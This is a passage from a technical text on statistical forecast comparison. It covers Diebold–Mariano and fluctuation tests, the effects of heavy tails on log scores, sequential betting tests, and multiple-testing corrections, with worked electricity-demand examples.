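When A is fitted only once, the test gets worse as the number of forecasts grows. If the first 25 days happen to average 0.3 GW, A forecasts 0.3 GW from then on and leads B by 0.03. If they average 0.6 GW, A trails by 0.12 from then on. These gaps cancel out over all the samples A might have been fitted on, but a single history contains only one such sample. The score differences are covariance stationary, so this example contradicts Diebold's claim that stationarity is enough. The test also requires differences far apart in time to be nearly independent.

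However, those rejections are wrong only as claims about the method. A fitted at 0.3 does forecast better than B, and the test correctly detects this. This distinction matters for large machine-learning models, which analysts often train once and then test over many origins. A significant result supports a claim about the two trained models. To compare their training procedures, the analyst would have to retrain the models on other stretches of data, since new random seeds on the same data show only part of the variation.

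With a rolling estimation window, the problem is much milder. The long-lasting correlation that Shin and Schor simulated can still require a very large bandwidth. McCracken found that a bandwidth as long as the estimation window made the false-rejection rate worse in small samples and better in large ones. The fixed-smoothing and block methods suit this situation. Low power is the bigger worry. When A used 75 observations instead of 25, it was better than B, but the test detected this in only 5% of samples with 175 forecasts and 41% with 1,000.

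### Window length as a hidden search

Because the window length is part of the method, trying several lengths means testing several methods. Inoue and Rossi simulated a researcher who tried every length from 30 to 170 on a series of 200 observations and reported the most significant result. Tests with a nominal 5% level rejected a true null hypothesis between 17.5% and 25.3% of the time. Trying only a handful of lengths still raised the rate above 13%. Searching over the date at which scoring starts also inflates the rate, and Hansen and Timmermann report that it can more than quadruple a 5% rate.

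Inoue and Rossi's own tests take either the largest absolute statistic or the average over all window lengths, and compare it with a critical value that allows for the search. They recommend lengths from 15% to 85% of the record. Searching over lengths can also uncover differences that one arbitrary length would miss. They compared economic models of exchange rates with a random walk. With the 120-month window from an earlier study, a model based on central banks' interest-rate rules forecast significantly better than the random walk for only two currencies, Canada's and Britain's. The search gave much stronger evidence for the economic models, mostly at short windows, which suggests that the relationships were unstable.

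The Giacomini–White hypothesis needs different treatment because it typically holds at one window length at most. Methods A and B, for example, tie only at 25 days. A large statistic somewhere in the range is therefore unsurprising, so Inoue and Rossi use the smallest statistic and reject only if the methods differ at every length.

An analyst can also let a rule choose the window length at each origin, using only past data. The rule is then part of the method, so the comparison needs only one test. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) develops such a rule for regressions on common factors estimated from many series. In its simulations with unstable relationships, the rule lowered RMSE more than a version that ignored the error in estimating the factors did.

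### When the winner changes

If one model forecasts better early in the record and the other does better later, their score differences can cancel out, and the Diebold–Mariano test may find no difference. The fluctuation test, which Giacomini and Rossi proposed in 2010, averages the score differences over a moving stretch of the record and checks whether the largest average is too big to be chance. The stretch is a fixed share of the record, such as 40%, so the test can still miss a short period when one model does better.

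Demetrescu and colleagues, who work in Dortmund and Duisburg-Essen, use much shorter stretches. Their test starts from

$$M = \max_j \frac{\sqrt{\tau}\,|\bar d_j|}{\hat\omega},$$

where $\bar d_j$ is the average of $\tau$ consecutive differences. They set $\tau$ to $0.3\,n^{0.65}$, rounded down, which is 9 for 200 forecasts. The critical value comes from extreme value theory, because $M$ is the largest of many averages.

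Short stretches also make the test less sensitive to estimation error. If estimation error shifts every score difference by 0.1 standard deviations and the differences are uncorrelated, the Diebold–Mariano statistic over all 200 forecasts moves by $0.1\sqrt{200} \approx 1.4$, enough to cause many false rejections. The average over nine forecasts moves by only 0.3 standard errors. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know how the forecasters fitted their models. In the simulations described earlier, with 100 observations in the first fit and 200 forecasts, the new test's false-rejection rate was 11.3% for instrumental variables, against 40.4% for Diebold–Mariano, and 9.0% for lasso and ridge, against 21.6%. For least squares the new test was slightly worse, at 7.3% against 4.5%.

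A second version allows for changing volatility by dividing the differences by a local estimate of their standard deviation. When the variance of the simulated shocks rose fivefold late in the record, this version falsely rejected the null hypothesis in 6.3% of simulations with the same sample sizes. An uncorrected fluctuation test with equally short stretches falsely rejected it in 61.5%.

This test has less power than the Diebold–Mariano test against a small, steady advantage. A constant lead of 0.2 standard deviations moves the Diebold–Mariano statistic by 2.8 but each nine-forecast average by only 0.6 standard errors. The theory covers powers of the point-forecast error, such as squared and absolute error, but not log scores. The test works best for questions about when one forecast beats another. For example, Demetrescu and colleagues found that the Survey of Professional Forecasters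 beat autoregressions and no-change forecasts mainly during recessions and was about as accurate in calmer times.

### Wording for each design

The table gives the strongest claim that a significant result supports, assuming the standard error is correct and the analyst fixed the design in advance.

| Design | Claim that a significant result supports |
|---|---|
| Stored forecasts of any origin, Diebold–Mariano test | A's forecasts scored better than B's over this period by more than chance explains. |
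| Both models fitted once, then tested over many origins | A as trained here forecasts better than B as trained here. |
| Both refitted on a fixed-length rolling window | Fitted this way to the latest 250 days, A forecasts better than B on average. |
| Models that aren't nested, with West's correction where needed | At their best parameters, A would forecast better than B. |
| Nested models, with the bootstrap or the Clark–West adjustment | The larger model's extra predictors contain information about the outcome. |
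| Many window lengths, with a critical value that allows for the search | A and B differ in accuracy for at least one window length. |
| Moving averages of the score difference | A and B differed in accuracy during at least part of the record. |

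## When a few extreme windows decide the result

Even a correct standard error is little help if one window out of 200 determines which model has the better average. This is a bigger risk with mean log-likelihood than with RMSE, because a log density has no lower limit.

Suppose an outcome is six standard deviations from the mean of a standard normal forecast. Its log density is −18.9. Under a Student t forecast with five degrees of freedom and unit scale, which has heavier tails, the same outcome has a log density of about −7.3. The normal has the higher log density near the centre, but by at most 0.10 nats. A forecaster who uses the normal instead of the t can therefore gain a few hundredths of a nat on most days and lose 11.6 nats on a day with an outcome this extreme.

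### One window against 199

Suppose model A scores 0.05 nats higher than model B in 199 windows and 18 nats lower in one. The mean difference is −0.040 nats, so B has the better mean log-likelihood, but the t-statistic is only −0.45. A won 199 of the 200 windows, so the sign test favours A with a p-value below $10^{-57}$.

The t-test couldn't have found B significantly better however large the surprise was. If the other $n-1$ differences all equal $c$ and the extreme one is lower by $g$, it reduces the mean by $g/n$ and makes the standard error exactly $g/n$, so

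$$t = \frac{c-g/n}{g/n} = \frac{nc}{g}-1,$$

which is never below −1.

The sign test indicates that A will probably score higher than B in the next window. Which model will accumulate more log-likelihood in the long run depends on how often A takes an 18-nat loss. The two break even if that happens once in 361 windows. One such loss in 200 independent windows is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 36 to one in 7,900, so this record can't show which model will accumulate more.

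The user has to decide whether the next window or the long-run total matters more. If an engineer overrides the model whenever a storm is coming, A's small daily advantage may matter more than its failure on one extreme day. Someone who bears the full effect of the surprise should care about the mean. In the betting interpretation, with one forecast per window, a bettor using A's probabilities against B's odds would have multiplied the original stake by about 21,000 over the 199 ordinary windows, but would have had only 0.03% of that stake left after the surprise.

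Squared error is usually less vulnerable, because an extreme outcome gives both models large errors and much of that error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose A forecasts 25.0 GW, B forecasts 25.3 GW and demand is 31 GW. The squared errors are 36.0 and 32.5, which differ by only about a tenth. If both models had instead issued normal forecasts with mean 25 GW and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 GW, their squared errors would be equal but their log densities would differ by 9.6 nats. The cancellation fails when the extreme value is in one model's forecast instead of the outcome, as when a single diverging sample path moves the predictive mean.

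### A record without surprises

The opposite failure is harder to notice. If A's 18-nat losses occur on average once in 200 windows, B has the better expected score, but 37% of records with 200 windows would contain no such loss. In those records, A would win every window by 0.05 nats, with almost no variation, and any of the tests would favour it overwhelmingly.

Coelho (2026) analysed this problem for prediction intervals in *Comparing tail forecasts*. The interval score of a 99% interval is its width plus 200 times the distance by which it missed the outcome. Suppose one forecaster's interval extends 2.5 GW either side of the mean and another's extends 3 GW. Whenever both intervals contain the outcome, the narrower one wins by exactly 1 GW, a margin the analyst knows in advance. If the outcome is 3 GW from the mean, the narrower interval incurs a penalty of 100 GW, which equals its total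 gain from 100 windows in which both intervals contain the outcome.

Only the misses therefore provide evidence about which forecaster is better, and Coelho argues that their number is the effective sample size. For some pairs of forecasters, every reliable test needs at least some fixed number of misses, however extreme the intervals are. The number of forecasts needed is then inversely proportional to the miss rate, so comparing 99% intervals takes about ten times as many forecasts as comparing 90% intervals.

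When few outcomes miss the forecast intervals, the Diebold–Mariano test tends to favour the forecaster with the narrower intervals. Coelho simulated two forecasters whose 99% intervals had equal expected scores but different widths. With 250 normally distributed outcomes, about seven missed the narrower interval on average. A two-sided 5% test should wrongly favour each forecaster in 2.5% of samples, but it favoured the narrower one in 12.0% and the wider one in 0.3%. With heavy-tailed outcomes and changing volatility, it favoured the narrower one in 18.6%. The test wrongly favoured the narrower forecaster more than 5% of the time in every design with fewer than 25 expected misses.

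The corrections for serial dependence don't solve this. In the 12.0% case, the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction lowered the rate to 11.9% and a version of the periodogram test lowered it to 10.8%. Both improve the variance estimate or the critical value, but the problem comes from skewness, which arises when one forecaster wins many windows by a little and the other wins a few by a lot.

Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts*, found the same bias when one forecaster really was better. The task was to forecast the 1% quantile of daily returns drawn from a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom and changing volatility. With 251 days of data, the test significantly favoured the true model in 0.5% of samples and a normal model in 10.1%. With 2,500 days, these rates were 8.6% and 0.8%.

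Real stock-market data show a similar pattern. Coelho compared six models in pairs on seven share indices in separate 250-day windows. The models forecast the 2.5% quantile of returns and the expected shortfall, which is the average return on days below that quantile. In the median window, the return fell below at least one of the two models' quantiles on nine days. Of the significant results, 73% favoured the less conservative model, the one forecasting the smaller shortfall. The ranking on all the other days contradicted 18.4% of these results, compared with 6.9% of those favouring the more conservative model. The gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 19.7 percentage points.

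Coelho's theorems cover interval, quantile and expected-shortfall scores, and apply to log-likelihood only by analogy. The difference between two log densities varies with every outcome, so ordinary days provide some evidence, but the skewness is similar. If two normal forecasts have the same mean and one standard deviation is 1.25 times the other, the narrower forecast can score at most 0.22 nats higher on any outcome, but it can score lower by any amount. When two models differ mainly in their tails, ordinary days provide very little evidence, and the number of extreme outcomes is a better guide to the effective sample size than the number of windows.

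### When more windows don't help

Collecting more data fixes these problems only if the score differences have a finite variance. Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, studied differences whose chance of exceeding a large value $x$ falls roughly as $x^{-\kappa}$. The variance is infinite if $\kappa$, the tail index, is below 2. They simulated differences with a true mean of zero in which 90% of the extreme values had the same sign. The table shows how often a nominal 5% Diebold–Mariano test and their alternative test each rejected the true null hypothesis.

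| Tail index | Diebold–Mariano, 1,000 forecasts | Diebold–Mariano, 100,000 forecasts | Subsampling, 1,000 forecasts | Subsampling, 100,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 71% | 71% | 50% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| 1.9 | 8% | 6% | 5% | 4% |

When the extreme values were equally likely to have either sign, the Diebold–Mariano test rejected between 3% and 8% of the time. The large distortions therefore come from heavy tails and skewness together. Subsampling recomputes the test statistic on many short stretches of the record and takes the critical values from the results, so it can account for both.

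Squaring an error halves its tail index, so if errors have an index of 3, their variance is finite but the variance of their squares is infinite. Subtracting one model's squared error from the other's removes most of this effect if their point forecasts stay close together. The log-score difference between two normal densities with different widths still grows with the square of the error, because the squared terms don't cancel. Between two Student t densities, the difference grows only with the logarithm of the error, so its variance is finite for any tail index.

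Frederiksen and colleagues also compared ten methods of forecasting the 5% quantile of daily changes in the won–dollar exchange rate over 6,333 days. Under the standard test, one volatility model was significantly better than all nine others. When they used subsampling instead, they could not reject the hypothesis that simple quantiles of recent returns were as good as the more sophisticated models.

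### Looking at the extreme windows

The easiest check is to plot the running total of the score differences. A consistent advantage appears as a steady slope. In the 200-window example, the line would climb slowly except for one drop of 18 nats. The same plot would show whether the copper model in the exchange-rate study lost its 26 nats in a few months, as its CRPS suggests.

The analyst should then find out what happened in the most extreme windows. If a meter failed and recorded zero demand, the analyst should correct or remove the window for both models. If the outcome was real, it belongs in the average. When windows overlap, the same surprising date can appear in several of them, so the analyst should count surprises by date.

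Reporting the result with and without the most extreme windows shows how much it depends on them. In the example, the mean difference is −0.040 nats with all 200 windows and +0.050 without the window that has the largest absolute difference. The rule for excluding windows should be symmetric, such as dropping the 1% with the largest absolute differences, and the analyst should set it in advance. The trimmed result can't replace the full one because it describes only ordinary windows. Trimming also can't reveal the effect of extreme outcomes that the record doesn't contain, so the report should give the number of outcomes outside, say, the narrower model's 99% interval.

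### Bootstrap-t and heavier tails

A bootstrap-t test replaces the usual critical values with ones that reflect the skewness of the data. For each resample of windows or blocks, the analyst subtracts the original mean difference from the resample's mean difference and divides by the resample's standard error. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these statistics replace −1.96 and 1.96.

In Coelho's simulation with 250 normal outcomes and 99% intervals, this lowered the rate at which the test wrongly favoured the narrower forecaster from 12.0% to 0.8%, and in the heavy-tailed version from 18.6% to 6.4%. On the share indices, a block version reduced the less conservative model's share of significant results from 73% to 51%.

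In the 200-window example, 37% of the resamples would leave out the surprise, and their standard errors would be zero. The bootstrap-t interval for the mean difference would then run from minus infinity to 0.06 nats. This interval is reasonable, since a single surprise puts no useful limit on how badly A might do on average. But if the record contained no surprise, no resample would either, and the bootstrap would be as misleading as the t-test. Bauer warns that bootstraps may be unreliable here because many short samples don't represent the process that produced them.

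Changing the model may be better than changing the test. If demand really is normal, using the Student t distribution from the beginning of this section lowers the log-likelihood by an average of 0.033 nats per forecast. But for an outcome six standard deviations from the mean, its log-likelihood is 11.6 nats higher than the normal distribution's. If these were the only two kinds of day, the Student t would have the higher mean log-likelihood whenever such outcomes occurred more than once in about 350 forecasts. If the analyst changes the model after seeing the extreme outcome, the new model needs new forecast windows, because the old ones influenced its design.

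CRPS is useful as a second score because an extreme outcome hardly affects the comparison between models. For an outcome six standard deviations from the forecast mean, the normal forecast has a CRPS of 5.44 and the Student t forecast 5.31. If CRPS and the log score rank the models differently, the extreme windows are one likely reason. But this insensitivity to extremes also makes CRPS a poor way to choose between models that differ mainly in how they handle them.

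### Clipping the score and scoring only extreme days

Some analysts clip the log score, for instance by replacing every value below −5 with −5. This limits how much one surprise can lower the mean, but it also makes the score improper, because forecasters can raise their expected score by ignoring rare events. Suppose a power station fails on one day in 1,000. A forecaster who reports that probability gets $\ln 0.001 = -6.9$ on the day of a failure, which clipping raises to −5. A forecaster who says failure is impossible also gets −5 on that day and scores 0.001 nats higher on every other day.

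A better approach is to mix each model's density with 1% of a very wide one, such as a uniform distribution from 0 to 60 GW, before scoring it. No outcome in that range can then score below −8.7, and the mixing lowers a model's score by at most 0.01 nats per forecast. The mixture is itself a predictive density, so its log score is an ordinary log score, but it evaluates the mixture rather than the original model.

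Scoring only the extreme days can also mislead, because it can favour a forecast whose tails are too heavy. *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails* (Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk, 2008) compares a standard normal forecast with a Student t forecast that has five degrees of freedom and the same variance. The Student t has the higher density everywhere below about −2.5, so it wins whenever only outcomes in that region are scored, even if the normal is the true distribution. In 10,000 simulated series of 2,000 normal outcomes each, this score almost always favoured the Student t. Amisano and Giacomini's test can have the same problem if its weights select the tail.

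The Student t forecaster assigns 1.2% of the probability to that region, while the true share is 0.6%. Because the score ignores all other days, there is no penalty for predicting too many extremes. The censored likelihood score adds one. For the lower tail, with a threshold $r$, it is

$$S(p,y) = \begin{cases}\ln p(y) & \text{if } y\le r,\\ \ln\left(1-F(r)\right) & \text{if } y>r.\end{cases}$$

On a day outside the tail, the score is the log of the total probability the forecast gave to such days. The Student t loses about 0.006 nats on each of these days, and over many days these losses outweigh its gains in the tail. The score is proper because it is the log-likelihood of a complete forecast, in which every outcome above $r$ counts as the same event.

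Diks and colleagues also propose a conditional version, which scores only the tail days and divides the density by the forecast's total tail probability. It tests the shape of the tail but not how often extremes occur, and that frequency matters to anyone setting aside reserves. In their simulation both versions favoured the true model, the censored one more clearly. Both still rely on very few observations, since only about 12 of 2,000 standard normal outcomes fall below −2.5.

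An analyst can also compare models on days that looked risky in advance. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, say that the condition must be known when the forecast is made. The analyst can therefore score only the days that had a storm warning the evening before. Scoring only the days on which a storm occurred would favour a model that always predicts storms.

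### Testing after every new window

Collecting windows until the result is clear, as someone worried about rare surprises may want to do, leads to too many false positives with an ordinary test. Henzi and Ziegel simulated an analyst who planned 600 forecasts but also ran a 5% t-test after 150, 300 and 450, stopping at the first significant result. The test rejected a true null hypothesis 12% of the time.

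Their alternative works like a series of bets. Suppose the null hypothesis is that model B's expected score is at least as good as A's in every window. The analyst starts with one unit of money and bets on A, multiplying the money after window $i$ by

$$E_i = 1+\lambda_i\frac{d_i}{c_i}.$$

Here $c_i$ is the most by which B could beat A in that window, and $\lambda_i$ is the share of the money at risk, between 0 and 1. The analyst has to know both before the outcome. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The analyst can therefore check the total after every one-step forecast and reject the null hypothesis as soon as it reaches 20.

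This protection reduces power, and the loss is greater for forecasts several steps ahead, because overlapping bets can't be multiplied together in sequence. Rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that A was better at some point, not that it was better on average.

Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, test the average instead. They construct a confidence sequence, a series of intervals computed one after each forecast, with a 95% probability that every interval contains the true average difference up to that point. They compared forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games, using a squared-error score for probabilities. From about the 10,000th game, the intervals showed that the betting odds had been better on average.

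These methods are hard to use with log densities because they usually need a limit on the score difference. For yes-or-no events, the two stated probabilities set that limit. But if A forecasts a normal distribution and B a Student t, B could outscore A by any amount, so $c_i$ is infinite and no bet on A is safe. A bet on B can be safe, because A can outscore B by at most 0.10 nats. The analyst can therefore show that the normal forecast is worse, but can't show that it is better without an assumption about how extreme outcomes can be. Coelho proves a similar result for expected shortfall.

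Choe and Ramdas prove their main theorems for bounded scores and suggest approximate confidence sequences as one way around this restriction. Coelho found that these sequences fail when misses are rare. In simulations with normal outcomes, 99% forecast intervals and equally good forecasters, a nominal 95% confidence sequence wrongly excluded zero at some point in 58–60% of runs. Most of these errors came early, before many misses had occurred.

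An analyst who needs to check results continuously could replace the densities with probabilities for a fixed set of ranges, such as demand in steps of 1 GW with an open range at each end. If both models give every range some probability, the largest possible difference between their scores is known before each outcome. However, a range with a tiny probability makes that limit very large, and the bets then have to be small. Coelho's confidence sequence for interval scores doesn't require the outcomes to be bounded, but it needed two to three times as many forecasts as the Diebold–Mariano test for the same power. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) provides a betting test for one model's calibration over time that remains valid whenever the analyst stops.

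## Testing many series, many models and both measures

Most comparisons involve more than one series and more than two models. An electricity supplier might test ten models on 100 substations and score them on both measures. Extra series can add evidence when one series is too short, but the analyst must put the scores on a common scale, allow for shocks that hit many series at once, and correct for the number of tests.

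### Putting series on one scale

Log-likelihood differences need no scaling, because changing the units shifts both models' log densities by the same amount. But multiplying a series by a constant $c$ multiplies its squared-error differences by $c^2$, so the series with the largest values can determine the result alone.

Suppose models A and B forecast the daily electricity use of a household and of a factory that uses 1,000 times as much. On the household, A has an RMSE of 2 kWh and B has 3 kWh. On the factory, A has 2,100 kWh and B has 2,000 kWh. The differences in mean squared error are 5 in A's favour and 410,000 in B's, so B easily wins the pooled comparison, although its RMSE is 50% larger on the household and only 5% smaller on the factory.

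The usual remedy is to divide each series' squared errors by its own typical squared movement in the training data:

$$d_{\text{scaled}} = \frac{(y-\mu_B)^2-(y-\mu_A)^2}{D}.$$

$D$ is the mean squared error, over the training data, of a forecast that repeats the value from one season earlier, or the previous value if the series has no season. If $D$ is 9 for the household and 9 million for the factory, the scaled differences are 0.56 in A's favour and 0.05 in B's, so A wins. Both models' errors must be divided by the same $D$, calculated from data before the first forecast origin. The square root of the average scaled squared error is the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE). The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is the equivalent measure for absolute errors.

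The choice of scaling determines how much weight each series gets. A supplier whose costs depend on the total error in kilowatt-hours may want the factory to dominate. Scaling can also give too much weight to a series that hardly moved during training, because the denominator used to scale its errors is close to zero. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) checked that none of the 100 forecasting tasks in their benchmark, *fev-bench*, had this problem.

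Another option is to divide B's RMSE by A's on each series and take the geometric mean of the ratios. By the earlier conversion, the logarithm of that mean is the log-likelihood lead A would have if both models forecast normal distributions with their best constant widths. But the ratios are unreliable when each series has only a few test values, because averaging ratios generally gives a different result from dividing the averages.

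### Average scores or average ranks

Ranking the models avoids the need to choose a scaling factor. The analyst ranks the models on each series and prefers the one with the lowest average rank. With two models this is the same as counting wins, so, like the sign test, it can favour a model that usually wins by a little but occasionally loses by a lot.

Using more series doesn't fix this, as Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026) showed by simulation in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*. They drew 100,000 test sets from a standard normal distribution and scored two forecasts, the true distribution and a normal with a standard deviation of 0.85. The average score favoured the true distribution every time. The table gives the true distribution's average rank, and a value above 1.5 means that the average rank favours the wrong forecast. The quantile scores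 are twice the pinball loss. The log-score column comes from a separate calculation for the same two distributions, not from the simulation.

| Test values per series | CRPS | 90% quantile score | 99% quantile score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.91 | 1.50 |
| 28 | 1.31 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.14 |

In 91% of test sets with four values, no outcome exceeds the narrower forecast's 99% quantile. That forecast then wins because its quantile is closer to the outcomes. Each of the few sets that do contain a large outcome counts as one loss, however large the loss is. On the log score, the two forecasts nearly tie when each series has four test values, and the narrower one would win on 64% of series if each had only one.

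Corani and colleagues also compared Poisson and negative binomial sales forecasts for products that sell only occasionally, using 30,490 series from the M5 competition. For the 97.5% quantile, the Poisson had the better average rank when the test set was short, but the negative binomial did when it was longer. For the 99.5% quantile, the Poisson had the better average rank even with all 28 days of test data. The negative binomial had the better mean scaled score for both quantiles, at every test length and with each of three scaling factors.

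Nobody knows the true distribution of these sales. Corani and colleagues treat the negative binomial as the right answer because longer test sets and earlier research favour it, so their simulation is stronger evidence. They recommend the mean scaled score, checked with at least two scaling factors, because propriety is a property of the expected score, and the mean estimates the expected score while the average rank doesn't. In their simulation, the geometric mean of score ratios also gave the wrong answer on sets of four values, favouring the narrower forecast by 0.5% even on CRPS.

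A second problem with average ranks is that adding a model can change the order of the others. The public benchmark GIFT-Eval (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) scores models on 97 combinations of dataset, sampling frequency and horizon, and its leaderboard sorts them by average rank. Sikder and Pillutla (2026) replayed the leaderboard's history in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*. In September 2026, three entries had average ranks of 20.59, 20.76 and 20.85. After three unrelated models joined, the same entries had average ranks of 22.24, 22.23 and 22.15, so their order reversed even though nobody had rerun them.

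Ranks have the advantage that no single series can dominate them. When Sikder and Pillutla compared GIFT-Eval's top ten by the geometric mean of scaled errors, one dataset accounted for more than half of the estimated variance in 28 of the 45 pairs. Their main test then rejected a true null hypothesis about 16% of the time instead of the intended 5%, compared with 5.2% for average ranks. The mean score measures the right quantity but can be hard to test with a few dozen datasets, so the analyst should then also report the largest share of the variance that comes from one dataset.

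### Many series on the same dates

A heatwave raises demand at every substation on the same day. If model A handles heat better than B, it will win on most substations that day, and those wins are largely one piece of evidence. Suppose there are $N$ series and $T$ dates, and the score differences of any two series on the same date have a correlation of $\rho$. If different dates are independent, the number of independent pairs that would give the same precision is

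$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{NT}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

With 100 series, 20 dates and a correlation of 0.1, the 2,000 pairs give only as much information as about 183 independent pairs. A test that treated all 2,000 as independent would have a standard error 3.3 times too small and would reject a true null hypothesis 55% of the time. Adding series hardly helps, because the effective number of pairs cannot exceed $T/\rho$, which is 200 here. Going from 100 series to 1,000 raises the effective number only from 183 to 198. Doubling the number of dates doubles it.

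The simplest solution is to average the score differences over all series on each date and test the 20 averages. If the averages are serially correlated, the corrections for dependence between windows apply to them as they would to a single series. When some series are missing on some dates, the analyst should divide each date's summed differences by the average number of series per date, so that every series-date pair has the same weight.

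Econometricians arrived at the same method while working with panel data, which track many units over time. In *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020) divide the overall mean difference by a standard error that Driscoll and Kraay proposed in 1998. This standard error includes the covariances between all pairs of series at full weight, so it is algebraically the same as one based on a long-run variance estimate computed from the date averages. In one simulation with 30 dates, 100 series and correlation mainly between neighbouring series, the test rejected a true null hypothesis 6.95% of the time at a nominal 5% level.

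An average difference of zero can also hide differences within groups. If A is 0.1 nats better for households and 0.1 nats worse for shops, and there are equally many of each, the overall difference is zero. Akgun and colleagues therefore propose a second test, whose null hypothesis is that the difference is zero within every group. The analyst has to define the groups before seeing the scores. Akgun and colleagues compared growth forecasts by the OECD and the International Monetary Fund for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016, and found strong dependence between countries but little difference between the forecasters.

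Averaging by date supports a claim about the same series on new dates. Someone choosing a pre-trained model wants to know how it would do on new datasets, which makes the dataset the unit of evidence. GIFT-Eval's 97 combinations come from only 28 datasets. Sikder and Pillutla simulated that layout with correlation within datasets. A bootstrap that resampled the combinations individually had a false-rejection rate of 10–35%, compared with 4.7–5.5% for a t-test on the 28 dataset averages. Their preferred test uses a clustered standard error, which allows any correlation within a dataset but treats datasets as independent, and it corrects for the small number of datasets. Its false-rejection rate was between 4.4% and 5.8% in all but the most extreme setting.

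### Correcting for the number of tests

Ten models form 45 pairs, so testing every pair on two measures takes 90 tests. If the models did not differ, an average of 4.5 tests would still be significant at the 5% level. These false positives tend to occur together, because a model that scores well by chance often beats several others. Even so, if the ten models are equally good and their scores have equal variances and correlations, the chance of at least one significant pair on a single measure is about 63%.

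The best remedy is to run fewer tests. If the question is whether a new model beats nine existing ones, there are nine comparisons on each measure instead of 45. For the tests that remain, the Holm correction limits the chance of even one false rejection:

1. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Reject only the hypotheses before it.

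With 90 tests the first threshold is 0.00056. Holm's guarantee holds however the tests depend on each other.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of rejections that are false. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, then rejects the hypotheses with the $k$ smallest p-values. The table shows both procedures applied to six invented p-values.

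| p-value | Holm threshold | Holm rejects | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | Yes | 0.0083 | Yes |
| 0.008 | 0.0100 | Yes | 0.0167 | Yes |
| 0.027 | 0.0125 | No | 0.0250 | Yes |
| 0.030 | 0.0167 | No | 0.0333 | Yes |
| 0.045 | 0.0250 | No | 0.0417 | No |
| 0.300 | 0.0500 | No | 0.0500 | No |

Benjamini–Hochberg rejects the third hypothesis, even though its p-value of 0.027 is above the third threshold, because the fourth p-value meets the fourth threshold. The procedure's guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence, but comparisons that share models don't always meet these conditions. It suits a survey of many scenarios, where a few false findings do little harm, while Holm is better when someone will act on a single result.

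On GIFT-Eval, Sikder and Pillutla compared each model in the top ten with the one ranked just below it, which made nine pairs. Only the ninth and tenth models differed significantly, with a p-value of 0.036. The Holm correction raised it to 0.33. Among all 45 pairs in the top ten, one of their exact tests gave 13 significant differences before the correction and one after it.

A model confidence set, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason proposed in 2011, replaces the list of pairs with a list of models that could be the best:

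1. Start with all the models.
2. For each model, compute how far its average score falls short of the average over the remaining models, and divide by the standard error of that shortfall. The largest result is the test statistic.
3. Resample blocks of dates, using the same dates for every model, to find how large this statistic would be if all the remaining models were equally good.
4. If the statistic is above the 95th percentile of those values, remove the model with the largest shortfall and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

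In large samples, the final set has at least a 95% chance of containing the best model, with no further correction for the number of models. If eight of ten models remain, the data can't rule out any of the eight as the best, but they may not be equally good. Each set covers only one measure. If the analyst builds a 97.5% set for each measure, there is still at least a 95% chance that both contain their best model. A model in both sets is a safe choice, but sometimes no model is in both.

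### One decision from two measures

An analyst who tests two measures can claim success on whichever one comes out significant. To prevent this, the analyst has to state, before testing, the rule for combining the two results. Suppose a supplier is deciding whether to replace model B with model A and uses one-sided tests of whether A is better.

| Rule for choosing A | Level of each test | Chance of a false claim |
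|---|---|---|
| A wins on the primary measure, named in advance | 5% | 5% |
| A wins on either measure, no correction | 5% | Up to 10% |
| A wins on either measure, corrected | 2.5% | At most 5% |
| A wins on both measures | 5% | At most 5% |
| A wins on log-likelihood and loses less than a stated margin on RMSE | 5% | At most 5% |

Naming a primary measure is the simplest rule and keeps the most power. Mean log-likelihood is the natural choice if the user needs the whole distribution, and RMSE if only the point forecast affects the decision. The analyst still reports the other measure with its interval but bases no claim on it.

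Requiring A to win on both measures needs no correction for multiple testing, because a false claim would require a false rejection on a measure where A isn't better. But requiring both reduces power. If A is better on both and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it, the chance that both succeed can be as low as 60%. A model that improves the distributions but leaves the point forecasts unchanged, as a good volatility model might, also fails this rule.

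A new model can be required to improve mean log-likelihood without worsening RMSE by more than a set margin. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) derives the error rates for a general version of this rule, used in online experiments, with $S$ success metrics and $G$ guardrail metrics. The new product must improve at least one success metric and must not worsen any guardrail metric by more than its margin. Testing each guardrail metric at level $\alpha$ and each success metric at $\alpha/S$ keeps the chance of a wrong approval at or below $\alpha$. For an overall power of $1-\beta$, each test needs a power of $1-\beta/(G+1)$. With log-likelihood as the only success metric and RMSE as the only guardrail, both tests use the 5% level, and each needs 90% power for an overall power of 80%. Raising the power of each test from 80% to 90% requires nearly 40% more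 windows.

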